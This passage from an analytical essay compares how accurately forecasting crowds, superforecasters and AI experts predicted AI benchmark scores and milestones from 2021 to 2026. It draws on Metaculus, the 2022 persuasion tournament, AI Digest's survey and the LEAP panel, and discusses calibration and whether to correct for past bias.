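| Benchmarks due in February 2023 | 11 | 55th | 54% |

A reader who adjusted the forecast using the crowd's record on the whole tournament would lower it slightly, while one who used its record on all the benchmarks would raise it by nine points. Narrower groups would also give different adjustments, because the crowd's underestimates came mainly from image benchmarks and from the two earlier deadlines. On language benchmarks, which seem closest to MATH, the outcomes were centred almost exactly on the crowd's medians.

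A reader who relied on the most natural reference class would therefore have left a forecast like the one for MATH alone, and that forecast turned out to be 43 points too low. The language benchmarks in the tournament were mostly old and heavily studied. The best score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, was already near 91%. These benchmarks offered little guidance about a new one on which the best system scored 7%. How new a benchmark is and how far scores can still rise may matter more than whether it involves text, but Prieto's data contain too few new benchmarks to test this.

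Records for narrower groups are also less reliable. The 11 language questions came from only five benchmarks, so one surprising paper could change their typical percentile a lot. Anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that supports the correction they already wanted. It is safer to choose the group before looking at its record. If two reasonable groups suggest different corrections, it is safer to apply one in between and widen the range.

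Metaculus warned that a good record on AI questions in general doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Its question set covered AI capabilities, company funding, new laws and export bans. A crowd could be good at forecasting whether a bill will pass but poor at forecasting how a new training method will affect a test score.

The bias may also have changed since 2023. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks so far, but he expected that forecasters had already learned from this to some extent. Most of the tournament's questions came due before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Metaculus opened a question on how far its later benchmark forecasts would still be too low, and invited users to adjust those forecasts if a large bias looked likely. If that prediction was correct and enough users adjusted for it, the bias would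 shrink, and a reader who also applied Prieto's correction would overshoot.

Errors in a more recent set of forecasts also varied by category, but in a different pattern. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and slightly overestimated economic indicators.

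## Superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its record doesn't show whether to trust people who know AI or people who are good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited both for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with an accurate record on earlier short-term questions. The others were experts, some on AI and the rest on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

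### Paying people to persuade

Most forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy once the outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback arrives so slowly. *The Extinction Tournament* also notes that nobody can collect a prize if the world ends.

For long-run questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. This makes sense if careful forecasters tend to reach the right answer independently. But a forecaster who thinks the other group is wrong will earn more by reporting that group's view than their own. The benchmark questions were due to resolve within about three years, so those forecasts could be scored against actual results.

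The institute also gave prizes for written arguments. According to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, these were meant to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Entrants in the Hypermind contest had no such reason to share what they knew.

Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Their repeated forecasts show how much they changed their estimates as well as how accurate they were.

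### Four results in AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. These results include scores on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, and gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

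| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters answered the Olympiad question with a year, so its figures should be the probability of a gold medal by the date it happened. The benchmark figures are less clear, but they most likely mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score on a continuous scale has a probability of essentially zero.

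To calculate that chance, you have to fit a curve to the few percentiles that participants gave. For example, the AI experts' final forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. If you fit a bell curve in log-odds, its standard deviation is (2.94 − 1.39)/1.645, or 0.95, and the chance of a score of 90% or more is about 20%. A bell curve in percentage points gives 14%.

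Both curves give only about a 5% chance of reaching 94.8%, the result that settled Barnett's question on Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure for the experts is 21.4%. The institute may have used a lower score, because the date of the question is unclear. Steinhardt says these questions are about 2024, while a post by the institute gives June 2025. The institute may also have averaged the individual experts' probabilities instead of using their median forecast.

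In a small group, one or two people can change the average a lot. If two of nine experts gave a result a 70% chance and the other seven gave it 7%, the average would be 21%, although most of them thought the result very unlikely. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered one of the long-run AI questions and nine answered another, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, one or two of them could account for much of the experts' lead.

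### Why 9.7% is weaker evidence than it looks

For a calibrated group, such figures should be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so four of them should average about 50%. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or less about 4% of the time.

But better language models improved all four results. If a single surprise determined every result, the four questions would provide no more evidence than one. An average of 9.7% or less would then come up nearly 10% of the time, and 24.6% or less about a quarter of the time. The actual case is somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

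Dependence between the questions also shrinks the experts' advantage. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, so the results seem to favour the experts by 65 to 1. If the questions were as closely linked as possible, the probability of all four results would equal that of the least likely one. That would be 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

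The Olympiad question also has the same selection problem as other date questions, because the institute would have left it out if no AI system had reached gold level by mid-2025. On the three benchmark questions, which don't have this problem, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 12%, and experts gave them 30%. Even if the three questions were independent, a calibrated group would get an average as low as the experts' about one time in eight, so the experts may have been reasonably well calibrated. A calibrated group would get an average as low as the superforecasters' less than 1% of the time if the questions were independent, and about 12% of the time if a single surprise caused all three outcomes.

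Steinhardt had ranked the experts above the superforecasters in 2023, before he knew the results. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he used Metaculus' newer forecasts as a stand-in, since they had a year of extra information. He checked how likely Metaculus thought it was that the 2024 scores would exceed each group's 95th percentile:

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
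| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |

A calibrated forecast gives 5% here at the start. News can move this chance up or down, but later forecasts should still average 5%. The chance can therefore rise to 50% at most one time in ten, or the average would exceed 5%. By the same reasoning, it can rise to 15% up to one time in three. If Metaculus's forecasts were sound, the superforecasters' MMLU forecast already looked poor, while the experts' MATH forecast gave little reason for suspicion.

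Steinhardt's median for MATH was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts'. He did better on this check because his 95th percentile was 97.5% instead of 95%, which he attributed to having practised calibration more. In log-odds, the gap between 95% and 97.5% is about as large as the gap between 50% and 67%.

### Experts expected more from technology

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and AI experts were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap between its most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

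Two climate questions on which the superforecasters' median forecasts were closer help explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

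The experts on AI and on climate technology both expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Unlike the comparisons between Steinhardt and Hypermind, these questions can therefore help to separate good judgement from optimism. The experts in the two fields were probably different people, so the results don't show that the AI experts were just optimistic by temperament. But people who work on a technology may expect too much from it, and in 2022 high expectations happened to be right for AI.

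### Simple rules as competitors

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would put a typical participant ahead of about 84% of the group. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

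The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always forecasts no catastrophe can't predict one, but it will score better than a sensible person who gives it a 2% chance, until the year one happens.

A rule can also be more accurate overall while doing badly on benchmarks. Suppose that, on some common scale, the trend rule's error is 2 points smaller than yours on each of 34 slow-moving questions and 15 points larger on each of four AI questions. The rule gains 68 points on the first group and loses 60 on the second, so its total error is 8 points smaller than yours, but it would still be a poor choice for the next AI question.

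Trend forecasts can change sharply when scores jump, as they did on the MATH benchmark. On 29 June 2022, a straight line through the best scores would have forecast about 7% for mid-2024. Google published Minerva's result the next day, and including it raised the forecast to an impossible 120%. Extending the same trend in log-odds gives about 98%, a much better forecast, but one that also depends on Minerva's result.

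A trend rule is more useful once a benchmark has several results from different teams, because one paper then changes the slope less. For a new benchmark, the rule mostly reflects whether a jump has already happened.

### What moved the superforecasters

At the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%. By the final stage, it was between about 89% and 95%. This range follows from Metaculus' later forecast, which had a median of 88.9% and gave a 25% chance of a result above the superforecasters' figure and a 15% chance of one above 95%. The increase looks like the result of persuasion, since the superforecasters had spent the time between stages discussing the questions, partly with experts who expected higher scores.

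Minerva is a more likely explanation. Half of the first-stage forecasts had come in by about July and half of the final ones by about October. Many superforecasters probably hadn't heard about a result that had just come out. Some may also have run out of time to revise, as Steinhardt acknowledged. The AI experts' first-stage forecasts were not nearly as low, perhaps because more of them had heard about the result.

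The size of the change fits this explanation. Minerva raised the best score by 2.6 in log-odds, and the superforecasters' 95th percentile rose by between 1.9 and 2.7. It would have risen by about as much if they had kept it the same distance above the record and not changed how quickly they expected AI to improve.

Argument still played some part in changing forecasts, because people have to learn of a result before it can affect their forecasts. One forecaster, whose explanation Steinhardt quotes, cited a comparison on Steinhardt's blog between Minerva's result and the Hypermind crowd's much lower forecast, and added, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". This forecaster had learned of the new record and also drawn a lesson about how forecasters tend to err. A cleaner test would have compared a group told only the new score with a group given both the score and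 the experts' arguments, but the tournament did not include one.

### Four months of debate without much agreement

The long-run questions are a better test of whether argument changes forecasts, because no result could settle them during the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's forecasts much, even though participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The groups disagreed most about AI.

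In ordinary advice experiments, people move about 40% of the way towards the other person's estimate. If the superforecasters and AI experts had both done that, the gap between their forecasts would have shrunk by 80%. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' final median forecast for the arrival of "advanced AI" was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. "Advanced AI" meant a system that could reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meet three other conditions. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the AI experts gave 46%.

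The superforecasters agreed more by the end of the tournament, while the AI experts agreed less. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38% on the date of advanced AI and by 42% on the Bostrom question. The AI experts' rose by 35% and 207%, but only five of them answered the question with the 207% rise, so one person could have caused most of it. For example, if five experts start at 40%, 44%, 46%, 48% and 52%, and the one at 52% moves to 75%, the standard deviation more than triples while the median stays at 46%. The superforecasters' narrowing is better evidence of a real change, though people can also converge by copying each other, which doesn't make them more accurate.

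Karger and Rosenberg's team think the stubbornness would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, the team points out that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts over the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk, and people who think others mostly agree with them have less reason to reconsider.

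A more charitable explanation is that many participants had probably already heard the arguments Hadshar lists, such as whether larger models would keep improving, whether training data would run out, and whether the last steps would be the hardest. An argument you have already taken into account shouldn't change your forecast again. That explains why the arguments had little effect, but not why the other group's disagreement had so little, since a careful person's different conclusion is evidence in itself.

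One argument for later dates was that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Dillon's yes-or-no questions gave this some support. But Metaculus forecasts of benchmark scores had more often been too low than too high, so lowering them to correct for optimism would have made them worse.

### Accuracy now and risk later

The participants who did best on the resolved questions didn't agree about long-run risk, so their accuracy doesn't give you a reason to adopt a particular view of it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

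Short-run skill may still be relevant, because accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If luck explained 70% of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2. The scores also covered every subject, so someone could do well by forecasting hydrogen prices accurately and still understand little about AI.

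For a benchmark forecast that resolves within two or three years, the tournament gives a modest reason to prefer AI experts to superforecasters, provided the experts write down full forecasts. You can also average the two groups' probabilities equally, which would have given 15% to the MATH result, 16% to the MMLU result and 32% to the QuALITY result. An equal average always gives an outcome at least half the probability assigned by whichever group did better.

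The same record is a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' views on long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%, and the benchmark results can't show which estimate is closer. Hadshar also notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy on short-range political and economic questions carries over to technical subjects or distant dates.

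More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

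## Surveys of benchmark forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Forecasters on Metaculus and in the persuasion tournament mostly underestimated the benchmark scores that AI systems would reach. Steinhardt and Prieto had both written about such errors by 2023, so later forecasters could have allowed for them. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, later asked its readers to forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. According to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, though they could skip questions.

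### Five forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, compared the median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model during the survey, and o3's reported scores appear in brackets.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
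| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code a system starts with, and a score of 1 matches that of a strong human solution.

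These forecasts were much better than the Hypermind crowd's in 2021. Four of the five results were still above the median forecast, though two of them only barely. Even if the crowd had no bias, at least four of five results would be above the median about 19% of the time, so the direction of the errors is weak evidence of bias. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the medians were too low by an average of 0.27 in log-odds, less than half the 0.58 of Hypermind's first year.

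Two of the results are also less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks untested models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents had forecast scores on a somewhat different test.

AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The group was young and expected very fast progress, unlike the superforecasters of 2022.

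### Right answers from wrong starting points

The median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, less than a point from the result, but that was partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% too low among people who responded before o3 was announced and about 10% too high among those who responded afterwards. It must mean percentage points, because a forecast 30% lower in relative terms would have been about 28%, and the earlier group's median was below o3's score of 24%. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%, and the overall median was accurate because it pooled the two groups.

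If OpenAI had announced o3 in February, the same people would have missed by about 30 points, an error almost as large as the Hypermind crowd's first one on MATH. With a November announcement, they would have missed by about 10 points in the other direction.

The Epoch AI post also describes its author's mistake on FrontierMath. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could do most of the graduate problems would score near 75%. But a problem's level was only a rough guide to whether AI could solve it, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump. Part of that jump came from who ran the test, since o3's best score in Epoch AI's own evaluations, which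 decided the result, was closer to 18.7%.

Respondents expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified because they thought the tasks suited reasoning models, companies were working hard to improve on this benchmark, and scores often rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI agrees with all three reasons and finds it slightly puzzling that the score didn't get closer to 90%.

Some of the error may come from the score forecasters started from. AI Digest doesn't count o3's 71.7%, because it was for the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. Under the question's rules, the record rose from 55% to 62% that December. Someone who started from 71.7% and forecast 88% was expecting a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds. The actual gain, from 62% to 80.9%, was about 1.0, so they would have been nearly right about the pace of progress. Some respondents, however, reasoned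 from 55%.

The highest achievable score may also have been lower than forecasters assumed. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, citing estimates that 5% to 10% were faulty. But a February 2026 OpenAI audit found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 16% of all 500. Across all of Epoch AI's runs, models had solved 87% of the problems at least once, a point below the median forecast.

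The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI identifies two likely causes from the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some respondents said the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a system that is good at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny.

AI Digest had also given respondents an outdated record of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1, an earlier OpenAI model. If respondents were forecasting a gain over the record, the same gain in log-odds from 45% would have given a median of about 71%, removing nearly half of the 20-point error. The result is also slightly uncertain because Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, of which its model solved 32, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. If the model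 had failed the missing task, the score would have been 80%.

The same thing happened with the survey's question about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error would have remained. Still, an outdated starting figure can explain part of a crowd's error, so it's worth checking what figure the organisers supplied before blaming the crowd's judgement.

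### Disagreement between people and the doubt within each

Accurate medians don't show that AI Digest's respondents were calibrated, because a chart of 400 best guesses gives little information about how unsure each person was.

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to survey AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, who on many questions give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. This lets the researchers split the variance of the combined distribution into the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Across all the questions where experts could express uncertainty, their own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

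Suppose the experts' medians for a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the typical expert's own uncertainty is also 10 points. The combined standard deviation is about 14 points. A 90% range based only on the medians would extend about 16 points on each side of the centre, and one that also included the experts' own uncertainty would extend about 23. If the wider range does contain 90% of outcomes, the narrower one will contain only about three-quarters. Murphy and colleagues warn that the bands in one of their charts, which show percentiles of the experts' medians, are not confidence intervals.

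The even split also suggests that the typical expert is overconfident. The experts' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts around that mean. If their ranges are wide enough, their stated variance should match that total. But their disagreement alone slightly exceeds their stated variance, at 51% against 49%, so they would be a little overconfident even if the mean forecast were always exactly right. Any error in the mean makes them more overconfident. This calculation treats medians as means and relies on averages over many questions, so it may not hold for benchmarks in particular.

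AI Digest's data allow a direct check, because respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast. On the five benchmarks, Epoch AI found that these ranges contained the result as follows:

| Benchmark | Valid ranges | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

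Of the 684 pooled ranges, 81% contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. The OSWorld share may have been calculated before a correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The pooled figure is far better than people achieve on trivia questions, but the ranges were not 684 separate tests, so it is weaker evidence of good calibration than that many separate tests would provide.

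These results are closer to five observations, because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome. In a crowd like LEAP's, people disagree with each other about as much as each of them doubts their own number. If the outcome equals such a crowd's median, about 80% of the members' 80% ranges will contain it. If the outcome is one standard deviation of the members' forecasts away from the median, only about 60% will. Individuals therefore look calibrated in years when the crowd's median is accurate and overconfident when it isn't. On revenue, where the median was too low by almost half, 57.7% of the ranges contained the result. Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the others.

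### LEAP's benchmark forecasts so far

LEAP's experts include highly cited computer scientists and senior staff at AI companies, but they have done worse than AI Digest's readers on the benchmarks with results so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The experts' median forecasts, collected between 20 November and 20 December 2025, were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

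A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

The record is the best score among several models, so with only 15 problems, luck tends to raise it. If five models each had a 14% chance of solving any one problem, and their results were independent, at least one model would solve five or more about one time in five. Luck could therefore explain part of the experts' error on the first result, but it wouldn't excuse their forecasts if scores kept rising. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

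Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025, and he gives 94% for September 2026. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' report expected 75% by 2030.

LEAP also asked about the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published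 a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' median implied a little under 1.2 doublings in the rest of the year, or one about every seven months. Mythos alone accounted for more than one doubling. Its result exceeded the public's forecast but not those of the other two groups, so whether those two forecasts were too low depends on results from the rest of the year. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

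Scoring such forecasts early, however, is unfair to the forecasters. A record score can't fall, so an early check can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. Any LEAP question where experts expected too much progress will look undecided until it closes. LEAP's apparent bias may therefore shrink as its remaining questions resolve. The forecasts that AI systems have already passed will still be too low, a few of them by a very large margin.

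### Forecasters who graded themselves

Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, far below the actual figure of about $30.5 billion. She remarked that the usual complaint is the opposite, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

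Lowering her 2026 forecasts for FrontierMath and the 50% time horizon because of this record would have made both worse. In January 2026 she expected a FrontierMath score of perhaps 80% by the end of the year, and by Todd's figures AI systems had reached 94% by September. She also forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, which by early March she thought was clearly too conservative.

Cotra also listed ten tasks for 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and harder versions of the same five about 20%. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. They had not clearly done any of the harder tasks, though she thought they had met the one about publishing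 a mathematics paper "in spirit". Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

This is a rougher measure than a benchmark score. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and their answers differed on whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party. She also notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

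In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project also graded its own work, *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. It concluded that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project preferred the 65% figure, which averages over categories.

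AI 2027's worst miss on a benchmark was similar to the AI Digest crowd's. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Members of the group behind the scenario who entered AI Digest's survey also tended to predict scores that were too high, in one case on SWE-bench Verified and in two others on RE-Bench. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion.

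The same report allows a test of a statistical extrapolation. In April 2025 the group published a model that projected METR's 80% time horizon forward, and progress since then has been 1.04 times as fast as one of the model's central paths. That path came from the model runs in which AI systems could outperform human programmers by March 2027, so it was a fast scenario, not the model's median forecast. The group's published graph also contained an error, and measured against the curve drawn there, progress was only 0.66 times as fast. An assessment of a forecast can therefore depend heavily on which version you check.

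Todd found that three of his five LEAP forecasts fell within his stated ranges and that he had predicted much too slow progress on the other two. Three out of five is about what he should expect if those are the 50% ranges that LEAP collects, but a poor result if he meant them as 90% ranges. Some of the five questions are still open.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast scores halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He had also been thinking in percentage points and hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

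### Whether to correct for the old bias

The AI Digest crowd may have done well because forecasters had learned from earlier errors, because this group was unusually optimistic about AI, or because it was lucky.

There is some sign that forecasters learned from earlier errors. Respondents argued that benchmark scores rise quickly once they start to move, which is the lesson Lifland drew from his failed forecast on MATH. Applying this lesson, they forecast a little too high on SWE-bench Verified, and again on FrontierMath after o3. But LEAP's experts were still much too low on LiveCodeBench Pro in December 2025, although the Forecasting Research Institute had by then published findings on the 2022 tournament that could have warned them.

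The group's optimism seems to have mattered more. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's readers expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath within a year. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, and his forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the panel's. The later forecasters expected lower scores even though they had several more months of evidence and an extra year for scores to rise.

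Being more optimistic than superforecasters helped in 2025, but greater optimism didn't improve accuracy within the AI Digest group. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others and were slightly less accurate overall, though Epoch AI found that the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Luck clearly played a part on FrontierMath, and five questions are too few to rule it out on the others.

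The table shows whether a correction based on an earlier crowd's error would have improved a later crowd's forecasts. Hypermind's first-year forecasts were too low by 0.58, so the table applies corrections of 0.58 and half that amount to the AI Digest medians. It leaves out RE-Bench because its scores aren't percentages.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Half correction | Full correction | Result |
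|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 91% | 93% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 69% | 74% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 67% | 73% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 47% | 54% | 40.7% |
| Average error in points | 10.1 | 8.9 | 8.4 | |

The full correction reduces the average error by less than two points. In log-odds, the average error barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.53. The correction removes nearly all the error on OSWorld but makes the error on FrontierMath much larger.

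The same correction would have been much too small for the worst underestimates. It raises the LEAP experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro from 14% to about 23%, but the result was at least 33%. It raises the pre-o3 FrontierMath forecast from about 11% to 18%, but the result was 40.7%. When these two forecasts were made, the best scores were below 10%, as on MATH in 2021. On SWE-bench Verified, where many respondents believed the record was already above 70%, the crowd's forecast was too high.

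A reader might therefore correct forecasts upwards only while a benchmark's best score is close to zero. This rule fits the cases here better than applying the same correction to every forecast, but it was made up after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit all of them. Cybench's best score started at 35% or 45%, and the crowd's forecast was still 20 points too low.

Correcting for a bias measured over a single year is even riskier. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project had good reason to think its forecasts of progress were too fast, and its members had pushed back their forecast dates for the most advanced AI during 2025. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times, five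 months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and its estimate measures the pace of research, not a score on a fixed test. But if the estimate is roughly right, a reader who in January had slowed the group's forecasts to 65% of their stated pace would have been correcting in the wrong direction by the autumn.
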